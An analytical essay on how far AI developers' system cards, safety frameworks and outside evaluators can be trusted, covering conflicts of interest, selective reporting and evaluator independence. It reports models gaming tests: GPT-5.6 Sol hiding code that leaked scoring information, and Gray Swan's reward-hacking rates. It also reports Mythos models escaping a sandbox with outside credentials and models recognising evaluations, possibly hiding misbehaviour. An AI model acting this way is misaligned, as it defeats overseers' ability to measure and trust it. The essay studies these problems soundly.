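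Disclosing a conflict of interest can leave the audience worse off, even though it is meant to help them adjust for bias. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, others when it was high. The conflicted advisers exaggerated more when they knew their conflict would be disclosed. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they did worse than they would have without the disclosure.

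The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected their advice to be discounted, or because the warning made them feel free to. Either way, disclosing who funded a report could make the report worse. The experiment was a game between strangers, and an evaluator with a reputation to protect might behave differently. The result is still a good reason not to assume that disclosure solves the problem, and it supports Epoch's decision to keep some FrontierMath solutions private.

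### Statements against interest

A traditional rule for weighing testimony is to believe a statement more readily if it is against interest, meaning that it harms the party making it. The economic models support this rule. In the cheap-talk example, the developer's warning is much more precise than its reassurance. In the persuasion example, a model that fails the developer's own test is certainly unsafe.

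Two of the historical cases also fit. Woodruff cast doubt on a laser he was responsible for, and Sweeney cast doubt on locks his own agency wanted to build. Both had good grounds, but two famous dissenters are weak evidence for a general rule.

The rule can also mislead. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a car salesman who tells some customers not to buy a particular car. He loses those sales but gains credibility with the remaining customers, who become willing to pay more. A developer could similarly admit to a minor weakness so that readers believe what it says about a major one. An admission is good evidence about what was admitted, but much weaker evidence that the rest of the document is honest.

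It can also be hard to tell whose interest a statement harms. ALPAC's two former machine translation researchers had already given up on the field, so their harsh judgment of it may not have gone against their own interests. Crawford and Sobel's result depends on an audience that knows the direction and size of the sender's bias. Without that knowledge, the audience can't tell whether a statement hurts the sender's interests or serves them.

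### Are alarming AI results against the developer's interest?

A developer that reports its model could help attackers break into computer systems may be acting against its own interest by inviting regulation. But it is also telling customers and investors that the model is very good with computer systems, which can serve its interest.

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written around the time of OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, Anton Leicht argued that test results showing worrying degrees of planning and scheming obviously helped OpenAI's claim to be on its way to human-level AI. Developers can encourage such results by deciding which evaluators get access and which findings to feature in a system card. Leicht didn't claim that the results were false, but he worried that the public would come to see evaluations as part of the companies' publicity and stop trusting them as a basis for policy.

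Evaluators also have incentives, he argues. Dramatic findings attract attention, and a headline about something a model did in 1 percent of trials attracts almost as much as one about 50 percent. Many prominent evaluation organizations also shared funders with policy groups that were campaigning for more evaluations. An outside evaluator who gains nothing from the developer's sales may therefore still benefit from alarming findings.

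Leicht's argument is stronger for some results than for others. Evidence that a model could help design a weapon implies scientific skill that a drug company might pay for. Evidence that a model cheats on its tasks is less likely to help sell it, because few customers want software that fakes its work. A developer's report of bad propensities is therefore usually closer to a statement against its own interest than a report of dangerous capabilities is. Leicht's example of scheming is harder to classify because it involves both planning ability and untrustworthiness.

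He also described the "rabbit-duck problem", named after the drawing that people can see as either animal. A typical finding is that a model does x under conditions y. People who already worry about x take this as confirmation that the model is dangerous, while others point to y and object that the testers asked for the behaviour. Leicht thought that both sides had a point but went too far. General improvement in a model often comes with dangerous capabilities without making the model more inclined to use them. But real users also give models bad instructions, so behaviour that a single bad prompt can produce is a legitimate concern.

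A 1979 experiment suggests that clearer results would only partly solve this problem. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave two invented studies to 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. One study found that the death penalty deters murder and the other found that it doesn't. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so the quality of the methods couldn't explain the students' preferences. Each side still found the study that agreed with it more convincing and better conducted. After reading both studies, students on both sides reported that their views had become more extreme.

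The first finding is less damning than it looks, because it can be reasonable to examine a surprising study more closely. Moving further apart after reading the same evidence is much harder to justify. But the students only reported how their own views had changed, which is a weak measure. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three large survey experiments, one on the death penalty, and found no sign that unwelcome evidence pushed people further in the opposite direction. Evidence may therefore still move sceptics of AI risk somewhat, even if they complain about the method.

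Leicht wanted evaluators to make their results less open to interpretation by testing propensities more often, estimating how much harm a capability would add in practice, and stating whether a result concerned the present model or only the direction of progress. He also wanted somebody, not necessarily the evaluators, to turn results into recommendations. At the time, no jurisdiction required a model to pass specific tests before release, and developers sold models despite worrying results. Leicht argued that if the results showed serious danger, evaluators should have been demanding that developers stop. If they only showed a trend, as he believed, presenting them dramatically would give politicians a reason to ignore later and more serious warnings.

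This part of his argument is now out of date. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 after worrying test results, and in 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. These actions are also the best answer to the suspicion that developers publish alarming results only for publicity, because a developer loses very little by publishing a frightening test result but gives up sales by withholding a finished product.

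But an expensive act is convincing only if its cost differs between those who have the quality in question and those who are pretending, as the MIT lecture explains for education as a signal to employers. Let R be the revenue a developer loses by withholding a model, P the value of the publicity, and H the harm to itself, such as lawsuits or a damaged reputation, that it avoids if the model really is dangerous. A developer with a dangerous model gains from withholding it if P + H is greater than R. A developer that is bluffing avoids no such harm, so it gains only if P is greater than R. Withholding therefore separates the two only when R is greater than P but less than P + H.

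Outsiders can estimate some of this. R is small if the developer lacks the computing power to serve many customers anyway, or if it can sell the model to a few selected customers at a high price. A launch date or sales plan from before the test would be good evidence that the developer gave something up. Even then, withholding a model shows only that the developer believes it is dangerous, and that belief could be wrong.

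## What do AI developers report about their own models, and how much does it show?

A developer learns about its model mainly from tests it designs, runs and scores itself. It publishes some of the results in a system card, along with its view of whether the model has reached any threshold in its safety framework. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply to use Mythos.

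### From a threat to a release

Developers choose which harms to test for, and a system card can't include a bad result on a threat that nobody tested for. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that nine of twelve developers monitor two to four areas of risk, such as weapons, hacking and loss of control. Most don't explain why they chose those areas, and none commits to a process for finding kinds of risk it hasn't thought of.

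Anthropic's framework separates help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and the model's *System Card* (2026) treats it as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Nobody can responsibly test for CB-2 by asking volunteers to make a new weapon, so Anthropic used other tasks, apparently as safer substitutes. For Mythos 5.2, 16 participants worked with the model on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 16 on one about rare earths. The blogger thezvi quotes the main results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

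Testers then have to elicit the model's best performance. Anthropic sometimes does this by removing obstacles. For example, it used a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 5.5, with less safety training, to test whether the model could run a covert influence campaign. But teams in the biology exercise for Mythos 5.2 reported significant operational problems, and Anthropic thought the software around the model might have caused some of them. If so, the same model might have performed better with better software.

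Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These scores are subjective, and participants can only guess how they would have done without the model, so a comparison group without access would be better evidence.

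Anthropic concluded from these results that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its CB-2 threshold. It cited "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how novel a minor variation was. thezvi agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it. The complaint is fair because the estimate of working days saved nearly doubled between two models without changing the verdict, so readers can't tell whether 30 days would have been enough.

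Anthropic has also changed the wording of the threshold. thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that a model used to meet it if it could significantly help people trying to make novel weapons. Now the model must be able to "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise", which is harder to satisfy. In the framework itself, Anthropic called this change a revision, but in a system card it called it a clarification.

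The remaining steps are to add safeguards and decide on release. Fable 5.2 uses programs called classifiers to screen requests and block dangerous ones. When they block a request, an older Claude model answers instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. Users will notice fewer blocks, but they have to rely on Anthropic's claim about robustness.

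Developers can change a card after publishing it. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) added a note that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and put the new results in an appendix. Revising a flawed test is good practice, but an official who had read the first version would have needed to check the card again.

### Similar scores, different verdicts

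Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its framework. OpenAI said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second cyber tier, which requires a model to carry out cyber operations completely autonomously, develop novel means of attack, and adapt to keep its access to a system.

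Astra and Mythos 5.2 scored similarly on two hacking tests, although these verdicts make Astra look much more capable. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of the 869 tasks, or 39 percent. Astra got a perfect score on the related ExploitBench, and thezvi describes Mythos 5.2 as having nearly maxed it out. The comparison is rough because the companies may have used different tools or time limits. But the difference in labels probably comes mostly from how each company worded its threshold, since the scores are far too close to explain it.

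Both verdicts also require a judgment about how closely the tests resemble real attacks. For example, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. Unless Anthropic excluded them, its training data could have included descriptions of some of these. A high score on known vulnerabilities is weaker evidence that the model can find unknown ones.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards are more alike than their labels. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI added stricter isolation and encrypted the model's files. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber work to a group of testers at first. Anthropic offers Mythos to organizations that pass its verification. An official comparing the two companies would learn more from who can use which abilities than from the label "Critical".

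### How fast is Anthropic speeding up?

Another of Anthropic's thresholds is about AI that speeds up AI research, which could leave less time to notice and fix dangers. The company asks whether AI has doubled its pace of progress. The evidence has been contentious all year, even though this sounds easier to measure than expertise in weapons.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued, partly on the basis of a staff survey, that the risk of its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model could automate research in a key field. Anthropic was probably right at the time, but its report didn't give readers enough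 evidence to establish that.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version was less definite and described exceeding a factor of 2 as plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

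The estimates published since then are close to 2, except one that uses other companies' models too:

| Estimate | How many times faster |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model | 1.7 |
| Outside calculation from one indicator in the private August report | 1.97 |
| Outside assessment in November, using Anthropic's own index of test scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same assessment with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
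| Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 | 1.88 (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28) |

The November figures come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviews. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the test scores are analysed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's main estimate is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

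Anthropic still wrote in the Mythos 5.2 card that it did not believe the model was doubling its pace of progress. thezvi objected that an estimate of 1.88 can't support this, since the result was 2 or more in 32 of the 100 times Anthropic refitted its trend. In Anthropic's defence, the estimate covers all causes of faster progress, while the threshold concerns only the part due to AI. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. On that assumption, an overall factor of 1.88 means a factor of about 1.7 from AI alone, and the overall factor would have to reach 2.25 before AI alone had doubled the pace. But the top of Anthropic's interval is 2.28, so the data are compatible with either verdict, and Anthropic's "not reached" is a judgment about which is more likely.

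The day after the release, Anthropic updated the prospectus for its planned sale of shares and disclosed that it had met the threshold after all. To meet it, the company must "observe or expect" enough acceleration, and Anthropic now expected it from future models. The card was about Mythos 5.2, so the disclosure doesn't strictly contradict it, but anyone who read only the card would have missed the more important news. Companies also have strong legal reasons not to mislead investors in a prospectus.

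Anthropic has also published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. Claude's share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Officials deciding how urgently to regulate would want to know this, but outsiders can't reproduce the result because they don't have the records of the work. Anthropic also used its own models to rate who had led the work. If those models always overstate Claude's share by a little, the rise could still be real, but if Anthropic used a newer model for the later ratings and it overstates the share more, some of the rise could come from the change of rater. Human raters could check for this on a random sample of tasks.

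Other measures give quite different impressions of Anthropic. Staff using its best internal model estimated in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because the answers took little effort and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company equally. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so METR couldn't publish it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help other companies go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

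### Scoring rules and selected results

METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures to over 270 hours if they counted as successes. A result can therefore depend heavily on one scoring rule, even when the developer doesn't choose the rule. In one attempt to cheat, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to score it.

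Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the model was roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 by the standard rule. It was far ahead by the most permissive rule. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants software written as requested, but less sense for someone worried about dangerous abilities, because getting around the tester's defences takes skill. The longest tasks take a person about a day, so an estimate of 270 hours is far beyond anything METR tested. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so another tester could get different results even with the same scoring rule.

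Developers can also make their models look better by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let some large developers test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

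Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score raises scores even if every version is equally good. Suppose each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. A developer that tests one version will on average get its true score. If it tests 27 and publishes the best, the published score will on average be about 20 points too high. The same selection effect can produce cost overruns on railways without anyone lying. Readers could correct for it if they knew how many versions the developer had tested, but they usually didn't.

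Some of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the developers that benefited. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said their policy on unreleased models was already public. But the argument about selection doesn't depend on trusting Cohere, because publishing only the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate a model's performance.

A test can also lose its value after developers have used it. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks. Any scores developers had already published on it remain in circulation, so officials who see one need to know whether people still trust the test.

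### What safety frameworks commit developers to

A safety framework should make selective reporting harder, because the developer says in advance what it will test and how it will respond. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the French nonprofit SaferAI, graded the commitments in twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 percent, if the framework didn't mention the subject, to 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores.

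| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
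| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since AI developers have had only a few years to build what aviation built over decades. The companies' existing commitments are a better comparison. A framework combining the best commitment on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent, so most of these commitments are feasible for at least one company.

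The scores measure what companies wrote, which can differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. A company could also score well for having a threshold even if it had set that threshold much too high. The exact ranking deserves little weight. Meta comes out slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch's assessment gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, because it looked at more than the frameworks. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. It disclosed this and published its reasons for all 780 scores so that others could check them. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that SaferAI had scored.

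All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining their risk tolerance, the most risk they are willing to accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. CB-2 has the same problem, since nobody outside Anthropic can say which result would count as crossing the threshold. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which also gives companies a legal reason to keep their commitments vague and therefore harder to violate.

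### Problems that good faith doesn't solve

A developer could still be wrong about its model even if it chose its tests fairly and published everything, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model from reaching anything outside it. The model could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5.

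This looks like a great improvement, but Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

If Mythos 5.2 were as prone to escape as Mythos 5, it would have to recognise about 92 percent of the scenarios as tests to score 3.1 percent. This assumes that Mythos 5 recognised none of them, and that a model never breaks out when it recognises a test and does so at rate r when it doesn't. A model that recognises a share s of the tests then has a measured rate of r × (1 − s). Recognising 92 percent seems high, so at least some of the improvement is probably real. It would help to know in what share of scenarios the model voiced suspicion, though a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

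METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of misbehaviour can therefore mean that a model is behaving better or that it is hiding more, and the test that produced the rate can't show which. Anthropic also draws on monitoring during training, records of internal use, outside testing and interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. These sources help because they make it harder for a model to behave well only when someone is obviously testing it.

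Outside tests have the same weakness, although they can rule out some explanations. The security startup Gray Swan measured how often models got a high score by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This spread suggests that training substantially affects these rates, unless some models are much better than others at spotting the tests.

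Even if a model never recognises that it is being tested, real use may involve situations the test didn't cover. In a paper published on 13 November, Anthropic argued that tests with a single prompt can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops (Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). For instance, a user might slowly change the context until the model gives an answer it would have refused at the start. In Anthropic's tests of longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations, so one overall score would be misleading.

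Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is in use. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in its products. This is a sensible way to learn what the model itself does, but an official can't tell from the resulting rates how often customers will get harmful help.

### Results that don't flatter the developer

Despite their incentives, developers publish results that make them look worse. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI disclosed that Astra's chain of thought, the text of its step-by-step reasoning, was substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in its agent tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. Both companies also disclosed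 in 2026 that their models had broken into other organizations' systems.

Compared with announcements of dangerous abilities, these admissions are closer to statements against interest. The reported drop in monitorability is especially credible because it weakens one of OpenAI's safety arguments. METR had praised the company for practices that keep a model's reasoning informative, and outside evaluators use that reasoning to catch cheating.

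But a developer can admit a problem without letting it affect the release. OpenAI disclosed the drop in monitorability in the same overview where it announced that Astra was available.

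## How independent are the outside evaluators?

People who distrust a developer's account of its own model can turn to outside evaluators, but these evaluators usually need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release, so the developer still has some control over what they can learn. The private evaluators SecureBio, METR and Accenture each fall short on a different aspect of independence. Government evaluators don't depend on developers for money, but their superiors have interests of their own.

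### Four days with Astra

SecureBio is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology. OpenAI gave it access to GPT-6 Astra before the public release and agreed to five business days of testing. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then received only four of those days. Under AEF-1, the standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

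In April SecureBio had tested two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 over eight calendar days, six of them weekdays, so it got less time with the newer and more capable model. Two cases don't establish a trend, but other evaluators are rushed too. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release and he expects this to get worse.

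In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave a rough idea of how much testing fits into four days. It could finish automated tests within a few days, but checking and writing up the results brought the total to one or two weeks. Testing that included manual elicitation, which it wanted before drawing meaningful conclusions about a worrying result, took another one to two weeks. Extensive probing by experts could take several more weeks. Evaluators may have become faster since then, but they also have more to test because models now work for long periods with many tools.

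A short test period also tends to favour the developer. Evaluators with less time to elicit a model's abilities are more likely to miss a dangerous one than to find one that isn't there. A tight deadline can therefore have the same effect as the lenient test in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, even if the only reason for it is a launch date.

Developers defend their control over timing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, says they engage outside assessors when and as deeply as is "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". In practice, the developer judges when that is. The Forum also says outsiders can do three different jobs. They can check the developer's own tests, run different tests using methods they choose themselves, or supply expertise and staff the developer lacks. A statement that outsiders tested a model could refer to any of the three,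 and the third may be closer to contract work than to an independent check.

### Money, offices and friendships

METR is more financially independent of AI companies than most outside evaluators. According to NPR, it takes no payment from the companies or their employees, apart from some free computing power for using their products. But METR disclosed that this free computing power, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to keep a "cordial relationship" with the companies. It also works out of Constellation, a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some people directly involved in the project had close personal relationships with company staff.

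None of this shows that METR has softened a finding. It told readers that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate, and later that Anthropic might already have crossed a warning threshold, neither of which was likely to please Anthropic. Its disclosures also deserve some credit, because they make METR look worse. But they are hard to use, since nobody can work out how far to adjust a time horizon to account for an evaluator's friendships at OpenAI.

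Evaluators that refuse AI companies' money need other funding, which often comes from charities. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that many evaluation organizations grew on donations linked to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have put large sums into reducing risks from AI. He sees this funding as a source of bias, along with the movement of staff between charities, evaluators and AI companies. He gives the example of the head of one evaluation body, who had previously advised OpenAI and worked for a charity that funds AI projects. These ties don't all favour the developers, though, because a donor who fears AI might welcome alarming results, while one with shares in an AI company might prefer reassuring ones.

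Accenture's conflict is more straightforward. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm would provide its first embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to that of an employee. Accenture already had a partnership with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the company whose risks it will assess. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the conflict. Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

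*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) had warned about this kind of arrangement a year earlier, citing Arthur Andersen. The accounting firm earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud. Accenture might avoid this by separating its evaluators from the staff who sell Anthropic's products, and by ensuring that the evaluators' pay doesn't depend on those sales. Readers would need to know whether it has done so.

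Embedded evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. Even an evaluator with full access to documents would learn less if staff did not speak candidly.

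### What AEF-1 asks for

AEF-1, a voluntary standard, is the main attempt so far to get evaluators to report such things consistently. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, published it in December 2025. The nonprofit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. The Forum's members wrote the standard and decide for themselves whether to follow it.

SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, explains how it applies the standard:

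- **Access and resources:** it asks for a version of the model close to the one customers will get, and another without safety filters or safety training. It reports which versions it received, for how long, and whether that was enough.
- **Conflicts of interest:** it sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but never accepts money that depends on the result. It discloses any funding or the lack of it, and the developer may not control its work.
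- **Control of the analysis:** it chooses the methods and decides how to interpret the results.
- **Methods and results:** it publishes enough detail about the tests for readers to interpret the scores.
- **Sensitive information:** developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove results because these look bad.

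The last rule is stronger than the terms METR accepted for GPT-5.6 Sol, which required OpenAI's legal and communications staff to approve the post. SecureBio also keeps some test questions entirely private, much as Epoch does with some FrontierMath solutions.

AEF-1 includes a checklist of questions about an evaluation's conditions and possible conflicts of interest. The Astra disclosure shows why the checklist is useful. Without it, readers might have seen SecureBio's results but not learned how little time SecureBio had, although the standard was less successful at getting SecureBio more time.

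In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman identifies gaps in the checklist. One question is whether anyone on the evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. It doesn't cover people who left such a job last month, recently finished consulting for one of these companies or have an offer waiting. Scientific journals commonly ask about past ties too, and PNAS, for example, goes back 48 months. Bak-Coleman also points out that the checklist has no specific question about shares held by a sister, or about whether an evaluator fears losing access for future evaluations.

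Bak-Coleman's best example is METR's November assessment of the pace of Anthropic's research. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR still answered "No" to simultaneous employment on its checklist, which was accurate but not very informative. METR did tell readers about the talks, since Bak-Coleman links to its own disclosures as his source. The talks matter because METR's estimate depended heavily on the choice of analysis, which left plenty of room for judgment. But it isn't clear whether a high or low estimate would have helped the evaluator get the job. A high estimate would have put Anthropic closer to its own warning threshold, but it might also have impressed investors before the planned share sale.

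AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling its evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. In November OpenAI named Goodfire, a startup, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Even without control, a rival's stake would raise the worry that the evaluator may be too harsh, rather than too lenient as is usually feared, because Anthropic might benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI.

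AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, which narrows some of these gaps. It should cover a pending job offer, for example. But it leaves the evaluator to decide what is relevant, and people are poor judges of their own conflicts. A specific question about jobs in the past four years would be easy to add.

The Forum has since asked for more than disclosure. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, states that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate. They should also have private conversations with staff and protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. Accenture would fail the condition on commercial business unless its partnership with Anthropic is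 insignificant, which seems unlikely because both companies promote it.

### Would stricter rules leave anyone to do the tests?

A ban on all of these ties would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems and has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, so their careers will probably have crossed with those of company staff. The field has a few dozen organizations worldwide. Former employees also know where a company's tests are weak, so excluding them could make evaluations more independent but less accurate, the same trade-off that Bonsall saw in bond ratings.

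This is a good defence of hiring someone who used to work at OpenAI. It is a much weaker defence of job talks during an evaluation, because the person could postpone the talks or leave the project. It also doesn't justify Accenture's two roles, since large consulting firms can turn down one of two contracts. Bak-Coleman cites a middle ground in the rules of two American heart associations, which let an expert with a relevant tie to a company join the discussion of a treatment guideline but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects.

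Evaluators have a similar excuse for accepting poor terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit, pointed out to NPR that no law requires an outside evaluation before release. He thinks the companies "have all the bargaining power". If SecureBio had refused to work in four days, OpenAI could have released Astra without SecureBio's test. It was reasonable for SecureBio to do the work and report the shortfall, because a competent team may still find something in four days that the developer missed.

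But the developer also gains from a rushed test. It can tell governments that outside experts examined the model, and few of them will check how long the experts had. The evaluator's reputation then supports the release of a model it didn't have enough time to assess properly. One evaluator can't change this by refusing, since the developer can find another, but several could if they all refused to let developers cite them for tests shorter than an agreed minimum. AEF-1 could be a starting point because the evaluators already share it, although a developer might respond by hiring a consulting firm outside the Forum.

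### Two government evaluators

UK AISI argued in 2024 that outside evaluators often have legitimacy because they are free of conflicts of interest. That overstated the independence of private evaluators, but it fits government evaluators better, at least financially. Government evaluators can also use secret intelligence about weapons and attackers, which private evaluators mostly don't have. Britain and the United States have given the job of evaluating AI to very different organizations. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly called CAISI.

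| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Staff | Among the world's largest safety evaluation teams, by its own account in 2024 | Small, with departures in 2026 |
| Place in government | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department |
| Access to models | By agreement with developers, before and after release | By agreement with developers, often before release |
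| Publication | Still publishing in 2026 | Stopped publishing model assessments in June 2026 |

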